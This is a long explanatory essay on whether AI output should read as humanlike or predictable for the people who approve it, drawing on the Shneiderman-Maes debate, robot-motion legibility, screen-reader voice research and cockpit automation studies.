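# When AI output should be predictable rather than humanlike for the people who supervise it

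## What do naturalness and predictability mean, and what does a supervisor need from an output?

AI systems now draft payments, clinical letters, contract clauses and software changes that take effect only once a person has approved them. Their designers must decide how this output should read. Most chatbots write roughly as a helpful colleague would, with greetings, first-person pronouns and wording that varies from one answer to the next. An older tradition in software design favours output that is plainly machine-made, with the same fields in the same order and one term for each thing. The choice most affects the *supervisor*, the person who must check, approve, correct or stop what a system produces or does. It matters most in a *high-oversight setting*, which is work where an output takes effect only after a responsible person has checked it, or while that person watches.

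Suppose an accounts clerk uses an AI system that compares invoices with purchase orders. One of its answers might run like this:

> Hi! I've had a look at invoice 2291 from Harlow for you. They're asking for £4,310, which is £160 more than the £4,150 on the order. I couldn't find a reason for the extra, but I think it's fine to go ahead. Shall I pay it?

The same facts could fill a fixed set of fields:

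| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Invoice | Harlow 2291 |
| Invoiced | £4,310 |
| Ordered | £4,150 |
| Difference | +£160 |
| Reason for difference | NOT FOUND |
| Recommendation | PAY |

For a single invoice, the two formats may be about equally easy to check, and a clerk new to the system might do better with the sentences, which explain how the figures relate. By the two-hundredth invoice, the fields are more appealing because the clerk knows that problems appear in the fifth line and can go straight there. The contradiction is also probably easier to notice when "NOT FOUND" appears above "PAY" than when the system says "I think it's fine", though whether people actually check less in the second case is an empirical question. But the fields give no protection if the system recommends payment whatever the discrepancy.

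### Naturalness and three kinds of predictability

*Naturalness* is how closely an output resembles what a person would say or write, in voice, tone, variety and social manner. It differs from *anthropomorphism*, which is when people attribute feelings, intentions or a personality to a machine. Natural output may encourage anthropomorphism, but people can also anthropomorphize machines that don't produce it, for example by attributing moods to a printer.

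"Predictable" covers at least three different properties, and arguments about AI style often slide between them.

- *Predictability of form* is how well a practised user can foresee the layout, wording and timing of an output. The clerk knows where the difference will appear before the answer arrives.
- *Predictability of meaning* is whether the same word, field or signal stands for the same thing every time. "NOT FOUND" could mean that the system searched the supplier's emails and found no explanation, or that the search crashed. If it means one on Monday and the other on Tuesday, the layout is perfectly regular and the clerk is still in the dark.
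- *Predictability of conduct* is how well a user can foresee what the system will do and where it will go wrong. A clerk has it who knows that the system never pays without a click, and that it tends to misread credit notes.

An output's style and its predictability can vary independently. Suppose the table had an extra field, such as "Confidence: HIGH", that the system filled in more or less at random. The form would be as steady as before, but the content would be erratic. Conversely, the chatty assistant could open every answer with a greeting, give the amount and then the discrepancy, always ask before paying, and fail only on credit notes. It would then behave very regularly while still sounding friendly.

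Naturalness and predictability can conflict, mostly in form and meaning, but they aren't two ends of one scale. People naturally vary their words. A writer who calls the same £160 "the difference", then "the extra", then "the overcharge" sounds more human than one who repeats a label, but the clerk has to work out whether the overcharge is a separate finding. A humanlike voice doesn't directly affect the system's conduct, since a greeting doesn't make payments erratic. If the voice makes conduct harder for users to predict, it presumably does so by leading them to believe that the system will succeed and fail where a person would.

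One confusion of vocabulary needs clearing up. In language modelling, "natural" text often means statistically probable text: a language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and text that scores well counts as natural or fluent. By that standard a stock phrase from an insurance form is extremely natural. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, illustrate the everyday sense with a pair of examples: "I love you!" feels more human than "2 + 2 = 4", though both are commonplace strings. Their measure of humanlike tone avoids raw probability by taking a ratio. For a text $s$, it is in essence

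$$T(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{"he said" or "she said"} + s)}{P(\text{"it said"} + s)}$$

with GPT-2, an early language model, supplying the probabilities. Whatever makes $s$ common or rare in general raises or lowers both halves of the fraction, so most of it cancels. What remains is how much better the text fits a human speaker than an inanimate source. "Hello!" scores above zero and a string of computer code below it. Four annotators judged samples of text by eye, and the scores tracked their judgements. The measure captures tone, which is only part of naturalness: it would register the "Hi!" in the invoice answer, but not the timing of a reply or a habit of rewording from one answer to the next.

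### What the supervisor has to do

Reviewing an output involves at least four jobs: noticing that something needs attention, interpreting what the output means, checking it against the world, and deciding what to do. In practice, clerks go back and forth between these jobs, but separating them is useful because they don't all depend on the same kind of predictability.

Whether a supervisor notices a problem depends mostly on the output's form. In a layout that never changes, an odd value or an empty cell stands out. Prose leaves no visible gap when something is left out, so the chatty answer would have read just as smoothly without the sentence about the missing reason.

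Interpreting depends on meaning. The clerk needs "NOT FOUND" to have one sense, and needs to know which.

To check an output, the clerk has to consult the order, the delivery note or the supplier. Nobody has time to do this for every line of every invoice, so the clerk has to choose what to check. Predictability of conduct is most useful here, because a clerk who knows that the system tends to make mistakes on credit notes can spend any spare time on those. But predictability can also lead to *complacency*, which is checking a system less than its error rate warrants because it has seemed dependable. A system has to be fairly regular before it can seem dependable.

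Deciding also depends, more immediately, on conduct. The clerk needs to know whether pressing "approve" sends the money at once or puts it in a queue that someone else reviews. The first quality that Shneiderman (1993) wanted from an interface, in *Beyond Intelligent Machines*, was a clear mental model of what is possible and what each action will do. He also wanted users to be able to repeat a sequence of actions, recover easily from errors and alter the interface to suit their needs.

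*Overreliance* is accepting a system's output when it is wrong, *underreliance* is rejecting it when it is right, and *appropriate reliance* is accepting the right outputs and rejecting the wrong ones. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behaviour. Trust is an attitude, so a clerk can distrust the system and still approve its answer because the workday is nearly over. Their account also counts inappropriate delegation as overreliance, meaning that someone gives the system a task it shouldn't have. Older work on automation uses "misuse" and "disuse" to mean roughly overreliance and underreliance.

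Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well someone supervises. If 10 of 200 recommendations are wrong, a clerk who approves everything without looking makes the right decision 95% of the time but overrelies on the AI in all 10 errors. A more suspicious clerk who rejects 40, including the 10 wrong ones, catches every error but underrelies 30 times and is right only 85% of the time. Which clerk is better depends on how much a wrong payment costs compared with a needless check. A style of output that makes people more willing to accept everything will look like an improvement in overall accuracy, but it may let through many more errors.

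Ibrahim and colleagues list humanlike language as one of many causes of overreliance on language models. Others include flattery, confident phrasing, interface design, and users' limited time and attention.

### Predictable and legible

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argued in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that making a robot's motion predictable can conflict with making it legible, meaning that its intentions are clear. The two depend on opposite inferences, since predictability concerns the path an observer expects when they already know the goal, while legibility concerns whether an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it from the first part of the path.

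Write $G$ for a goal, $\xi$ for a whole path and $\xi_{S \to Q}$ for the part of it from the start $S$ to the current position $Q$. Then

$$\text{predictability:}\quad P(\xi \mid G) \qquad\qquad \text{legibility:}\quad P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q})$$

To put numbers on these, Dragan and colleagues assume that observers expect efficient action, an idea they take from psychology. A path with cost $C(\xi)$ has probability proportional to $e^{-C(\xi)}$, so cheap, direct paths are the predictable ones. Bayes' rule then gives the other direction:

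$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{-C(\xi_{S \to Q}) - V_G(Q)}}{e^{-V_G(S)}}\, P(G)$$

where $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest possible cost of getting from $Q$ to $G$. In words, a goal is plausible if the movement so far, plus the best way on from here, would make a reasonably efficient route to it.

A robot arm is reaching for one of two bottles. Both are 60 cm ahead of the hand, one 10 cm left of centre and one 10 cm right, and the arm's target is the one on the right. In this invented example, each centimetre of path carries a penalty of 0.3, and the observer initially thinks both bottles equally likely. If the hand goes straight to the target, the observer should be about 72% confident at the halfway point that it is reaching for the right-hand bottle. If the hand instead swings out to a point 15 cm right of centre, and turns in when it is just as far forward, the route is about 3 cm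 longer. It is also less predictable, since an observer who knew the goal would find it only 0.39 times as probable as the straight line. But it is more legible, since an observer who didn't know the goal would be about 93% confident at the turn.

Exaggerating a robot's movements can make its intent easier to read, but only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far a planner could exaggerate the movements. Novice observers read the robot's intent better within that limit, but beyond it the motion became confusing and their confidence in knowing the intent dropped significantly.

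In text, the goal is the verdict an output is heading for, or the action an AI agent plans to take, and the path is the words the supervisor has read so far. Suppose every report on an invoice opens with the same four paragraphs about procedure and gives the verdict in the last line. A reader who knew the verdict could nearly recite the report, so it is highly predictable, but it is illegible until the end. An agent's plan can have the same fault if it lists twelve steps in the usual format, all routine except the ninth, which permanently deletes a folder.

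Predictability and legibility conflict less in text than in a reaching arm. A hand has to cross the space in front of the bottles before it reaches one, but a document can state its conclusion in the first line every time, which makes it both predictable and legible. The two can still conflict in exceptional cases. If a report has to show quickly that one invoice is unlike the others, breaking the template is one way to do it, much like the swing of the arm. The risk is presumably the same, that too many departures will leave readers unsure what any of them means. This is reasoning by analogy, because the experiments tested novices watching moving robots, and a trained clerk reading a form is a different case.

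### The old argument about humanlike software

People were debating whether software should behave like a person long before chatbots. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has argued against it for over forty years. In 1980 he worried that natural-language front ends would narrow researchers' thinking, lead to needlessly complex systems and exaggerate public fear of computers. In 1992 he debated the question on a conference panel with the designer Brenda Laurel, who presented her side in *In Defense of Anthropomorphism* (1992).

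The 1993 column is the fullest early statement of the case against humanlike computers. Shneiderman objected to calling computers "intelligent", partly because the label limits designers' ambition and partly because treating machines like people may lead to treating people like machines. Two of the column's arguments bear directly on supervision. Intelligent or adaptive machines tend to be less predictable, so users "worry about what will change next". Users who think the computer is an intelligent being will also feel less responsible when something fails. Shneiderman collected newspaper headlines that left out the human operators, such as "Victims of Computer Error Go Hungry".

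The column's evidence is weaker than its argument. It cites usability studies at Maryland in which users wanted mastery and control, and it lists commercial failures. In the one experiment it describes in detail, 18 users did better searching for houses with sliders and a map than with a natural-language query program. This is reasonable evidence about searching for houses in 1992, but because the experiment compared a visual tool with typed questions, it is almost no evidence about whether on-screen text should use the word "I".

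Shneiderman's companion piece, *A nonanthropomorphic style guide* (1993), is about wording. Its subtitle refers to curing "the Humpty Dumpty syndrome", which Cheng and colleagues explain as language that gives technology human qualities. Shneiderman thought such language could mislead and confuse users and undermine their sense of their own humanity. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the range of wording with the welcome screen of a quiz. The machine-like version, "This is a multiple choice exercise," is more informative than the humanlike one, "Hi! I am going to ask you some questions."

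By 1997, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory had built software agents, programs that learn a user's interests and act on the user's behalf without waiting for instructions. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) records two public debates between her and Shneiderman. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, in which users act on visible objects and see the result at once. Maes thought this couldn't scale because the Web was vast, unstructured and constantly changing, and most new users had no training. She also argued that people with too much to do have always delegated. Even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she said, she still wouldn't fix it. One of her group's agents sold second-hand CDs. The owner might tell it to start at $12, go no lower than $9, and finish within two months, and the agent would negotiate on its own within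 those limits.

Shneiderman's reply emphasized responsibility. He argued that humanlike representation deceives users, interferes with prediction and weakens their sense that the outcome is theirs. When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, he said operators need a clear predictive model of what their actions will produce. Without one, they switch off automation that might have helped, which is underreliance. In an emergency, he added, people can "only do what's rehearsed and predictable". Maes answered the same question by saying she had deliberately worked where errors do little harm. If an agent suggests the wrong web page, "it is not a big deal". She expected it to be very hard to build agents that always did the right thing.

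That exchange nearly establishes what they disagreed about, which was less than the title suggests. Maes said that most agents had no humanlike face and that the most successful ones were practically invisible. She also insisted that users must understand what an agent does and never feel out of control. Shneiderman conceded "half a point": software could adapt in clever ways below the surface, as a car engine does, provided that what the user saw stayed predictable. They still differed over users and stakes. Shneiderman had in mind trained professionals with well-structured tasks, while Maes had in mind untrained people facing a mess of information, where mistakes did little harm.

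The supervisor of a modern AI system resembles both Maes's users and Shneiderman's. The clerk delegates because there are too many invoices, as Maes's users would, but is also trained and held responsible if the money goes to the wrong place, as Shneiderman's would be. Shneiderman had the stronger argument about how output should look to such a person, and Maes hardly contested it. But Shneiderman was badly wrong about the market. He cited talking bank tellers and Microsoft's Bob, a cartoonish home interface, as proof that the social interface had no future, and chatbots have since made it ordinary. We can learn little about supervision from his examples or from the popularity of chatbots, because few people who bought Bob, or who chat with an AI system in the evening, are signing off on work.

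A machine with a plain manner can still surprise its user. At the debate, a colleague, Alan Wexelblat, took photographs with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and nearly all of them came out blurred. Wexelblat didn't know that the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, which was usually a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman accepted part of the blame because he hadn't explained this. Nothing about the camera was humanlike, and its conduct was completely regular to anyone who knew the rule. Predictability of conduct therefore depends on what the user has learned as well as on the machine.

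The same limit applies to his more recent proposals. In *On AI Anthropomorphism* (Shneiderman and Muller, 2023), he objected to a chatbot's refusal that began "My apologies, but I won't be able to help you" and preferred a sentence stating that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 not to respond to requests of that kind. He calls the urge to make machines seem human a "zombie idea", according to a *New York Times* article by Kashmir Hill excerpted on FlowingData. His version of the refusal correctly places responsibility with OpenAI, but a supervisor learns no more from it than from the original about which rule the request broke or whether a rephrased request would get the same answer tomorrow. The new wording is less natural, yet its meaning and the system's behavior are about as hard to predict as before.

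## Why do many expert screen-reader users choose robotic voices?

Few people have more practice with machine output than blind users of *screen readers*, programs that speak the contents of a screen. Some listen to one synthetic voice for most of the working day, for years. Many choose a robotic voice even though they could use a humanlike one. A long-standing favourite is Eloquence, a speech engine from the 1990s with a flat, buzzing delivery. Many people know it as the voice of JAWS, a commercial screen reader for Windows, and Apple added it to the iPhone in 2022.

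Speed is a large part of the reason. Experienced users set the speech rate far faster than normal talking, and not all voices that sound good at a normal pace stay clear at that rate.

### How voices work, and how they break

*Formant synthesis* computes speech from rules, without recordings. The vocal tract resonates at certain frequencies, called formants, that distinguish one vowel from another. In "ee" the lowest two are very roughly 300 and 2,300 hertz, and in "ah" 700 and 1,100. The program starts with a buzz at the pitch of the voice, or a hiss for sounds like "s", and filters it to concentrate its energy at the right frequencies. It says a word by moving the filters from one set of target frequencies to the next, and it speaks faster by making the same moves in less time.

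*Concatenative synthesis* joins pieces of a real speaker's recordings. In its diphone version, each piece runs from the middle of one sound to the middle of the next, so every sound contains a join. Unit selection, a later version, draws on a much larger stock of recordings and uses longer pieces where it can, so it has fewer joins and usually sounds more natural.

*Neural synthesis* trains a network on recorded speech and the matching text until it can generate speech for new text. Nobody writes rules for how long a vowel should last. The speech can be very hard to tell from a human voice, but the network has also learned which sounds match the words on the screen, and it can get that match wrong.

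Speeding up a voice made from joined recordings brings the joins closer together, along with small mismatches that a listener barely notices at a normal pace. Trouvain (2007), in *On the Comprehension of Extremely Fast Synthetic Speech*, lists the timings for one such voice, a diphone voice, saying the German phrase "Vorsprung durch Technik". The phrase has 18 sounds and lasts about 1.2 seconds, so there are about 15 joins a second. At double speed there would be 30, and at the fastest rate Trouvain tested, more than 60. A formant voice has no joins. Speeding it up still shortens each sound, but the same rules produce every instance of a word, so a listener can get used to how it sounds.

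### What daily users asked for

TalkBack, the Android screen reader, was the biggest source of requests to Google's speech engine, so Google had a practical reason to ask blind people about voices. In late 2014 and 2015, it studied 90 people in England, the United States and Spain who all had some vision loss and used synthetic speech every day. *Text-to-speech for individuals with vision loss* (Podsiadło and Chahar, 2016) reports the results of 14 focus groups and 90 individual listening sessions.

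The groups distinguished factual use from leisure. Factual use meant getting something done, such as navigating a device, working, or handling messages. For this, people wanted a voice that started without delay and stayed intelligible at high speed, and they accepted a robotic voice if it did both. For books and news, they wanted a voice that was pleasant over long periods, with natural rhythm and intonation that made the text easier to follow. Even so, every participant said they used synthetic speech for a book only when no recorded audiobook existed.

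Preferences also depended on experience. People new to the technology took time to get used to a voice, and preferred one that sounded human and spoke at a roughly human pace. Experienced users adapted to new voices quickly and cared more about what a voice let them do.

The finding most relevant to AI output is that experienced users preferred consistently robotic speech to speech that sounded human only some of the time. The groups felt the same way about emotion. They found an expressive reading that didn't quite work disruptive, and worse than a steady neutral one even where the passage called for feeling. One plausible reason is that people use stress and intonation as clues to meaning. If a voice usually stresses the right word, listeners learn to rely on stress and are misled when it falls on the wrong one. This can't happen with a flat voice, because it gives listeners no stress to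 rely on.

The participants still called naturalness very desirable, provided it didn't add delay or make speech less intelligible, because a natural voice takes less effort to listen to. They also disliked voices that sounded harsh or commanding. Podsiadło and Chahar report the points that came up in every group, not how many participants made each one, so we can't tell from the study what share of expert users prefer a robotic voice.

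The same study's listening tests compared human reading styles, using samples from professional voice actors speaking normally, so they don't show whether people prefer a robotic sound to a human one. Participants rated and compared the voices for use in a screen reader. They most liked voices that were calm, mature and "friendly but detached", and disliked highly expressive ones that sounded like a radio DJ or a children's storyteller. A voice can be natural without being chummy, as a newsreader's is. These results may be the more useful half of the study for AI text, because a chatbot's greetings and enthusiasm are closer to a reading style than to the acoustics of a voice.

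Later work on learning and entertainment fits the distinction between leisure and factual use. For *Designing Conversational Multimodal 3D Printed Models with People who are Blind* (2023), Reinders, Butler and colleagues built a talking model of the solar system. One of their blind co-designers found its original voice robotic and unpleasant, and all four in that session preferred neural voices. Seven other blind people then tested the model and mostly chose voices by how pleasant they were, though one said they might pick the robotic voice from their own screen reader because it was familiar. Two with mild hearing impairments found human voices easier to understand, which is a good reason not to assume that all blind users have the same preference.

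*Synthetic Speech for Audio Description* (2024), from the British sight-loss charity RNIB, asked 37 people to grade synthetic narration on television clips. For a rugby match, nine gave the voice the top grade, "human-like", and eight gave it an F. The documentary clip did much better, with 21 top grades. Audio description has to fit the mood of a programme, so the voice needs to sound natural, which isn't necessary when someone is looking for the "Send" button.

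### What listeners understand at high speed

People don't necessarily understand their preferred voice best. Trouvain's pilot tested comprehension with 28 German texts of about 100 words each, at seven speeds from 3.5 to 17.5 syllables a second. The listeners were nine sighted students with little or no experience of synthetic speech and two blind students who used the JAWS formant voice every day. Trouvain expected them to understand the diphone voice better than the formant voice, because it was more natural and handled pauses, intonation and abbreviations better.

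Between 8.8 and 14 syllables a second, both blind and sighted students found the formant voice easier to understand than the diphone voice. At 17.5 syllables a second, the blind students could still follow the formant voice, but no one could understand the diphone voice. The sighted students followed only about half of the formant speech at 10.5 syllables a second, and almost none of it at faster rates.

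The blind students knew the formant voice well, so habit could explain their result. The sighted students didn't know it, and they also found it clearer than the diphone voice over a range of fast speeds, which suggests that the joins were a problem. But only two of the listeners were blind, and Trouvain had listeners rate their own comprehension, from "everything" to "nothing at all", rather than testing it objectively.

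One text in the same experiment happened to be full of hyphens, and the formant voice read each one aloud as "Bindestrich", the German for "hyphen". The sighted students' comprehension dropped sharply, but the blind students had no trouble, presumably because they were used to hearing punctuation read aloud and could ignore it. A regular, predictable interruption may hardly affect a practised user even if it ruins the text for a newcomer.

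Moos and Trouvain (2007), in *Comprehension of Ultra-Fast Speech*, compared robotic formant speech with speeded-up recordings of a human speaker. Sighted listeners understood the human recordings better, but blind listeners who used speech synthesis daily understood the robotic voice better, even at very high speeds. The blind group heard 17 to 22 syllables a second and the sighted group only 9 to 14, however, so the groups' results might differ because of speed as well as practice.

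The advantage looks less secure in a larger group. Stent, Syrdal and Mishra (2011), in *On the Intelligibility of Fast Synthesized Speech for Individuals with Early-Onset Blindness*, compared two formant synthesizers with two unit-selection ones. Their 36 participants, all blind since before the age of seven, transcribed grammatical but meaningless sentences, so they couldn't guess words from context. Speed clearly affected accuracy, but the effect of synthesizer type was only a trend (p = .08). One formant engine stood out, with its male voice keeping accuracy above 0.8 at every speed from 300 to 550 words a minute. Familiarity with a synthesizer also seemed to slow or cancel the loss of accuracy as speed increased.

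One sizeable web-based experiment points the other way. In it, 355 listeners transcribed the same sort of meaningless sentences from eight synthesizers at 200 to 450 words a minute. The two unit-selection systems were the most intelligible across the speeds, and one of them matched speeded-up human speech. Valentini-Botinhao, Toman and colleagues (2014), in *Intelligibility analysis of fast synthesized speech*, point out two weaknesses of that comparison. The systems used different speakers, and nobody reported how each one sped up its speech. Those are fair objections, but a good voice built from recordings can evidently stay intelligible at well over twice normal talking speed. Trouvain's diphone voice had a join inside every sound, so it was probably close to a worst case for joined recordings. The evidence for formant voices is strongest at extreme speeds and with listeners who know the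 voice, and it is stronger for some engines than others.

Valentini-Botinhao and colleagues tested the effect of regularity more directly. They compared synthetic voices that were sped up by compressing everything by the same factor with voices that imitated how people talk fast, which is to shorten vowels more than consonants and cut the pauses. The voices came from a statistical model trained on recordings of people reading at normal speed and as fast as they could. The 20 English listeners understood uniform compression better at every speed. At double speed, they got fewer than 20% of words wrong when the normal voice was compressed uniformly, against more than 40% with methods that altered the length of each sound separately. Even with plain human recordings, a normal reading compressed by a computer was clearer than a real fast reading.

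The German results were more mixed. At about one and a half times normal speed, sighted listeners did better with voices based on the fast recordings. At double speed, the best methods performed about equally well. At triple speed, uniform compression was again clearly better for both blind and sighted listeners. Imitating how people speak quickly helped, if at all, only at speeds close to human speech.

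### Do experts really listen at 800 to 900 words a minute?

Screen-reader users sometimes put their listening speed at 800 to 900 words a minute. Trouvain's results are in syllables a second, so testing the claim needs a conversion:

$$\text{words a minute} = \frac{60 \times \text{syllables a second}}{\text{syllables per word}}$$

Converting between syllables per second and words per minute is awkward because the number of syllables per word varies. Valentini-Botinhao and colleagues give both measures for their test sentences. Their normal German voice spoke 4.5 syllables a second and 153 words a minute, or about 1.77 syllables per word. The English voice spoke 3.8 syllables a second and 207 words a minute, or only about 1.1 syllables per word, because the sentences consisted mostly of very short words. Ordinary English prose is nearer 1.5. The table shows how much this variation affects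 the conversion.

| Syllables a second | German test sentences | English test sentences | English prose at 1.5 syllables a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 120 wpm | 190 wpm | 140 wpm |
| 10.5 | 360 wpm | 570 wpm | 420 wpm |
| 17.5 | 590 wpm | 950 wpm | 700 wpm |
| 22 | 750 wpm | 1,200 wpm | 880 wpm |

Some of the blind listeners in Moos and Trouvain's study still understood speech at 22 syllables a second, or about 880 words a minute of ordinary English. Exceptional listeners can therefore follow speech at this speed, but it is not typical of expert users. The two blind students in Trouvain's study could follow 17.5 syllables a second, about 590 words a minute in German, but both said that this speed exhausted them after about half an hour and that they usually listened a little slower.

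The broadest measurements are lower still. Bragg, Reinecke and Ladner (2021), in *Expanding a Large Inclusive Study of Human Listening Rates*, tested 1,409 online volunteers, of whom 268 were visually impaired. Participants picked out rhyming words, answered yes/no questions such as "Do all animals speak fluent French?" and transcribed short sentences. The speed went up for anyone who got a batch of six essentially right, and down for anyone who didn't. The average came to 298 words a minute, where typical human speech runs at 120 to 180. (Here a "word" means five letters, so comparisons with the other studies are rough.)

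Visually impaired participants averaged 301 words a minute, almost the same as the 297 for sighted participants. Bragg and colleagues still conclude that visually impaired people generally listen faster, based on a statistical model that accounts for age and native language. But the model predicts an advantage only for younger people. It adds 7.36 points for being visually impaired, on the screen reader's 100-point speed scale, and this advantage shrinks by 0.21 of a point with each year of age. By about 35 it is gone, and after that it becomes a disadvantage.

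Practice seems to matter more than blindness itself. Fewer than half of the visually impaired participants used a screen reader, and those who did had clearly higher listening rates than those who didn't. Of the 28 visually impaired people who passed one of the two highest speeds, 24 used a screen reader. Some people can listen that fast without this practice, since 28 sighted people also passed one of those speeds and only one of them used a screen reader. But only about 2.5% of sighted participants reached that level, compared with 18.5% of the 108 people who described themselves as blind. Because everyone heard the same voice, the study can't show which kind of synthesis is best. The results suggest that people who choose robotic voices for speed are an unusually skilled minority, even among people with impaired vision.

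### Listeners can be wrong about what they understand

A recent experiment gives a reason to be careful with both the preferences reported in focus groups and the comprehension grades Trouvain's students gave themselves. In *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (Tuttösí, Lim and colleagues, 2026), 56 French speakers listened to synthetic English sentences and had to tell apart words such as "peel" and "pill". The vowel in "peel" tends to be longer, so stretching a word makes listeners more likely to hear "peel".

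Listeners' sense of clarity didn't match which words they got right. When the program stretched all the target words, errors on words like "pill" rose from about 17% to 29%, yet listeners rated these sentences as more intelligible than the unstretched ones (8.18 versus 7.63). A more selective version, which slowed the speech only around words like "peel", halved the errors on those words from 60% to 30%, but listeners didn't notice that it was helping. Slowing down isn't always harmful, since stretching whole sentences also cut errors on "peel", though it raised them on "pill".

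In a similar finding from Bragg and colleagues, several sighted volunteers complained that the test was too slow for them, when it had slowed down because they were making mistakes. "I'm insulted that it spoke slowly," one wrote. None of the visually impaired participants made this complaint.

These results weaken any argument that rests on liking alone, whether the liking is for Eloquence or for a warm human voice. I would not throw out the experts' testimony, though the reason has to come from their circumstances:

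 someone who works through a screen reader all day sooner or later finds out that they misheard a date or a name, while a volunteer rating a single sentence usually doesn't.

### Neural voices in a screen reader

Neural synthesis offers a humanlike voice with no joins between recorded segments, but it does not necessarily end the old trade-off. In January 2026 Samuel Proulx, a screen-reader user and developer, tried two neural voices in a screen reader. They skipped words, misread numbers, spoke after a delay, and lacked controls that older synthesizers provide.

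An add-on that connects the neural engine Supertonic to the free screen reader NVDA illustrates how this happens. In *Supertonic TTS for NVDA*, which is apparently Proulx's own page and so not an independent source, fastfinge writes that the speed control "only pretends to work" because turning it up makes the voice skip words instead of saying them faster. Users can't change the pitch. The engine is fast for its sound quality but still too slow for real-time use, and fastfinge recommends keeping it for "say all", the command that reads a document straight through. The software is at an early test stage, so these are faults of one implementation and not of neural speech in general.

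Even a short delay matters to a screen-reader user, who may press a key, hear the start of a label, and move on hundreds of times an hour. Podsiadło and Chahar's groups ranked delay second only to intelligibility, and said they would notice any response that wasn't instant.

Skipped words are worse than garbled ones, especially for someone who has to approve what they hear. A listener who hears a garbled word knows to go back, but if the voice drops the "not" from "do not release the payment", the sentence still sounds complete. The more fluent the voice, the harder the omission is to notice. The chatty invoice answer had the same problem, since it would have read smoothly without its key sentence.

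Later products address some of these complaints. In August, Kushnir (2026) announced a public beta of Runa TTS, which brings ReadSpeaker's neural voices to VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader. Users can set the rate and pitch of each voice, which restores some of the lost control. But a rate setting doesn't guarantee that a voice responds instantly or reads every word at high speed, as Supertonic's example shows.

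On Windows, NV Access' *NVDA 2026.1* added support for 64-bit voices that use Microsoft's standard speech interface, which gives users more engines to choose from. In March 2026, a contributor to the AppleVis forum thread *Help enabling Microsoft Neural Voices for SAPI 5?* knew of plans to integrate Microsoft's own neural voices with NVDA but of no actual development. The contributor preferred to open Microsoft's Narrator when they needed a good voice and then go back to NVDA. This is the same division by task that appears in Podsiadło and Chahar, with a separate program for each mode.

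Developers are also still working on rule-based voices, and some want them to sound more natural. Release notes by tgeczy, *TGSpeechBox v2.99*, describe an open-source formant synthesizer with livelier intonation and more natural rhythm. Its developer wants it to stay crisp at most speeds. One change made the voice both more regular and more natural by removing sudden jumps in syllable length caused by tiny differences in stress. In July 2026, a user in AppleVis's *General TTS Discussion Thread* called Eloquence responsive but thought some of its voices sounded odd.

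### "Predictable" as an accessibility rule

A screen-reader user needs a predictable page as well as a regular voice. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, covers this in its Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. Under the guideline titled "Predictable", pages should "appear and operate in predictable ways".

Its detailed requirements cover all three kinds of predictability. For form, menus that recur across a site must keep their items in the same relative order. For meaning, controls that do the same thing must have consistent labels. For conduct, moving to a field must not by itself trigger a major change, such as opening a new window, and changing a setting may trigger one only if the site has warned the user.

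Such rules exist because a screen reader turns a page into a single stream of speech. If the search box moves, a sighted person can see that at a glance, but a blind person may have to listen through half the page to find it.

The guideline doesn't require machine-like language. Labels need to be consistent but not necessarily identical, so "Go to page 4" and "Go to page 5" are fine, and a site could call its help button "Need a hand?" as long as it did so everywhere. A consistent label can still be wrong. An accounts system that used "Total" on every page for a figure that left out tax would satisfy the rule about consistent labels but mislead its users.

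### What carries over to AI text

Like an expert screen-reader user, the clerk on the two-hundredth invoice takes in large amounts of similar material from one source, under time pressure, to get a task done. Both have good reason to learn a fixed format. The focus groups' dislike of voices that were only partly natural also suggests that an AI system that uses emphasis, hedges or a worried tone correctly most of the time may be harder to work with than one that never uses them, because the reader will come to depend on those signals. This is an inference from voices to text and would need testing.

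Preferences for AI output should also vary by task and by person, as they do for screen-reader voices. The same blind user may want Eloquence for email and a human narrator for a novel, so it makes little sense to ask which style someone prefers without specifying the task. New supervisors may need fuller, more natural explanations than they will want a year later.

The benefit of practice is harder to carry over to AI output. Expert listeners have often spent years with a voice that hardly changes. A supervisor has little chance to build up comparable skill, because AI developers replace their models every few months and a chatbot may word the same finding differently from one day to the next. A fixed template could stay the same while the model behind it changed. The clerk would then still know where to look, but might not notice that the new model makes different mistakes.

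The biggest difference between a screen reader and an AI system is that the screen reader's voice only reads out content written elsewhere, so the choice of voice doesn't affect whether an email or an AI-written image description is accurate. The listener can also check the voice against the original text by having a doubtful word spelled out. An AI system that writes text chooses both the claims and the wording, and the supervisor has to judge both. The screen-reader studies measured how well people take in words, which helps with noticing and interpreting, but they didn't measure whether people catch false statements they have heard clearly. A format that lets the clerk read invoices twice as fast will improve supervision only if the clerk uses some of the time saved to look at the orders.

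## How does predictable behaviour help people who oversee automation?

A clerk can read every field of an output correctly and still misjudge what the system is about to do. People who supervise aircraft and industrial plants had this problem decades before chatbots, and the research on them is mostly about how predictably the machines behave. Those machines had dials, lights and abbreviations but hardly any humanlike manner, so the studies are good evidence of how much predictability helps a supervisor. Only the few results about the form or meaning of what the supervisor reads bear directly on style.

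### Surprises in the cockpit

During the 1980s, airliners acquired flight management systems, computers that can fly most of a route from a plan the pilots type in. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how pilots worked with these systems. The systems have many *modes*, settings that determine what the automation does with an instruction, and pilots had at least five ways just to change altitude. A *mode error* is an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the current one, such as typing a password with caps lock on.

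With a word processor, a mode error happens only when the user does something. Cockpit automation can also change mode without an immediate command, for instance when the plane reaches a programmed altitude, so pilots can make a mode error by doing nothing. They need *mode awareness*, the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

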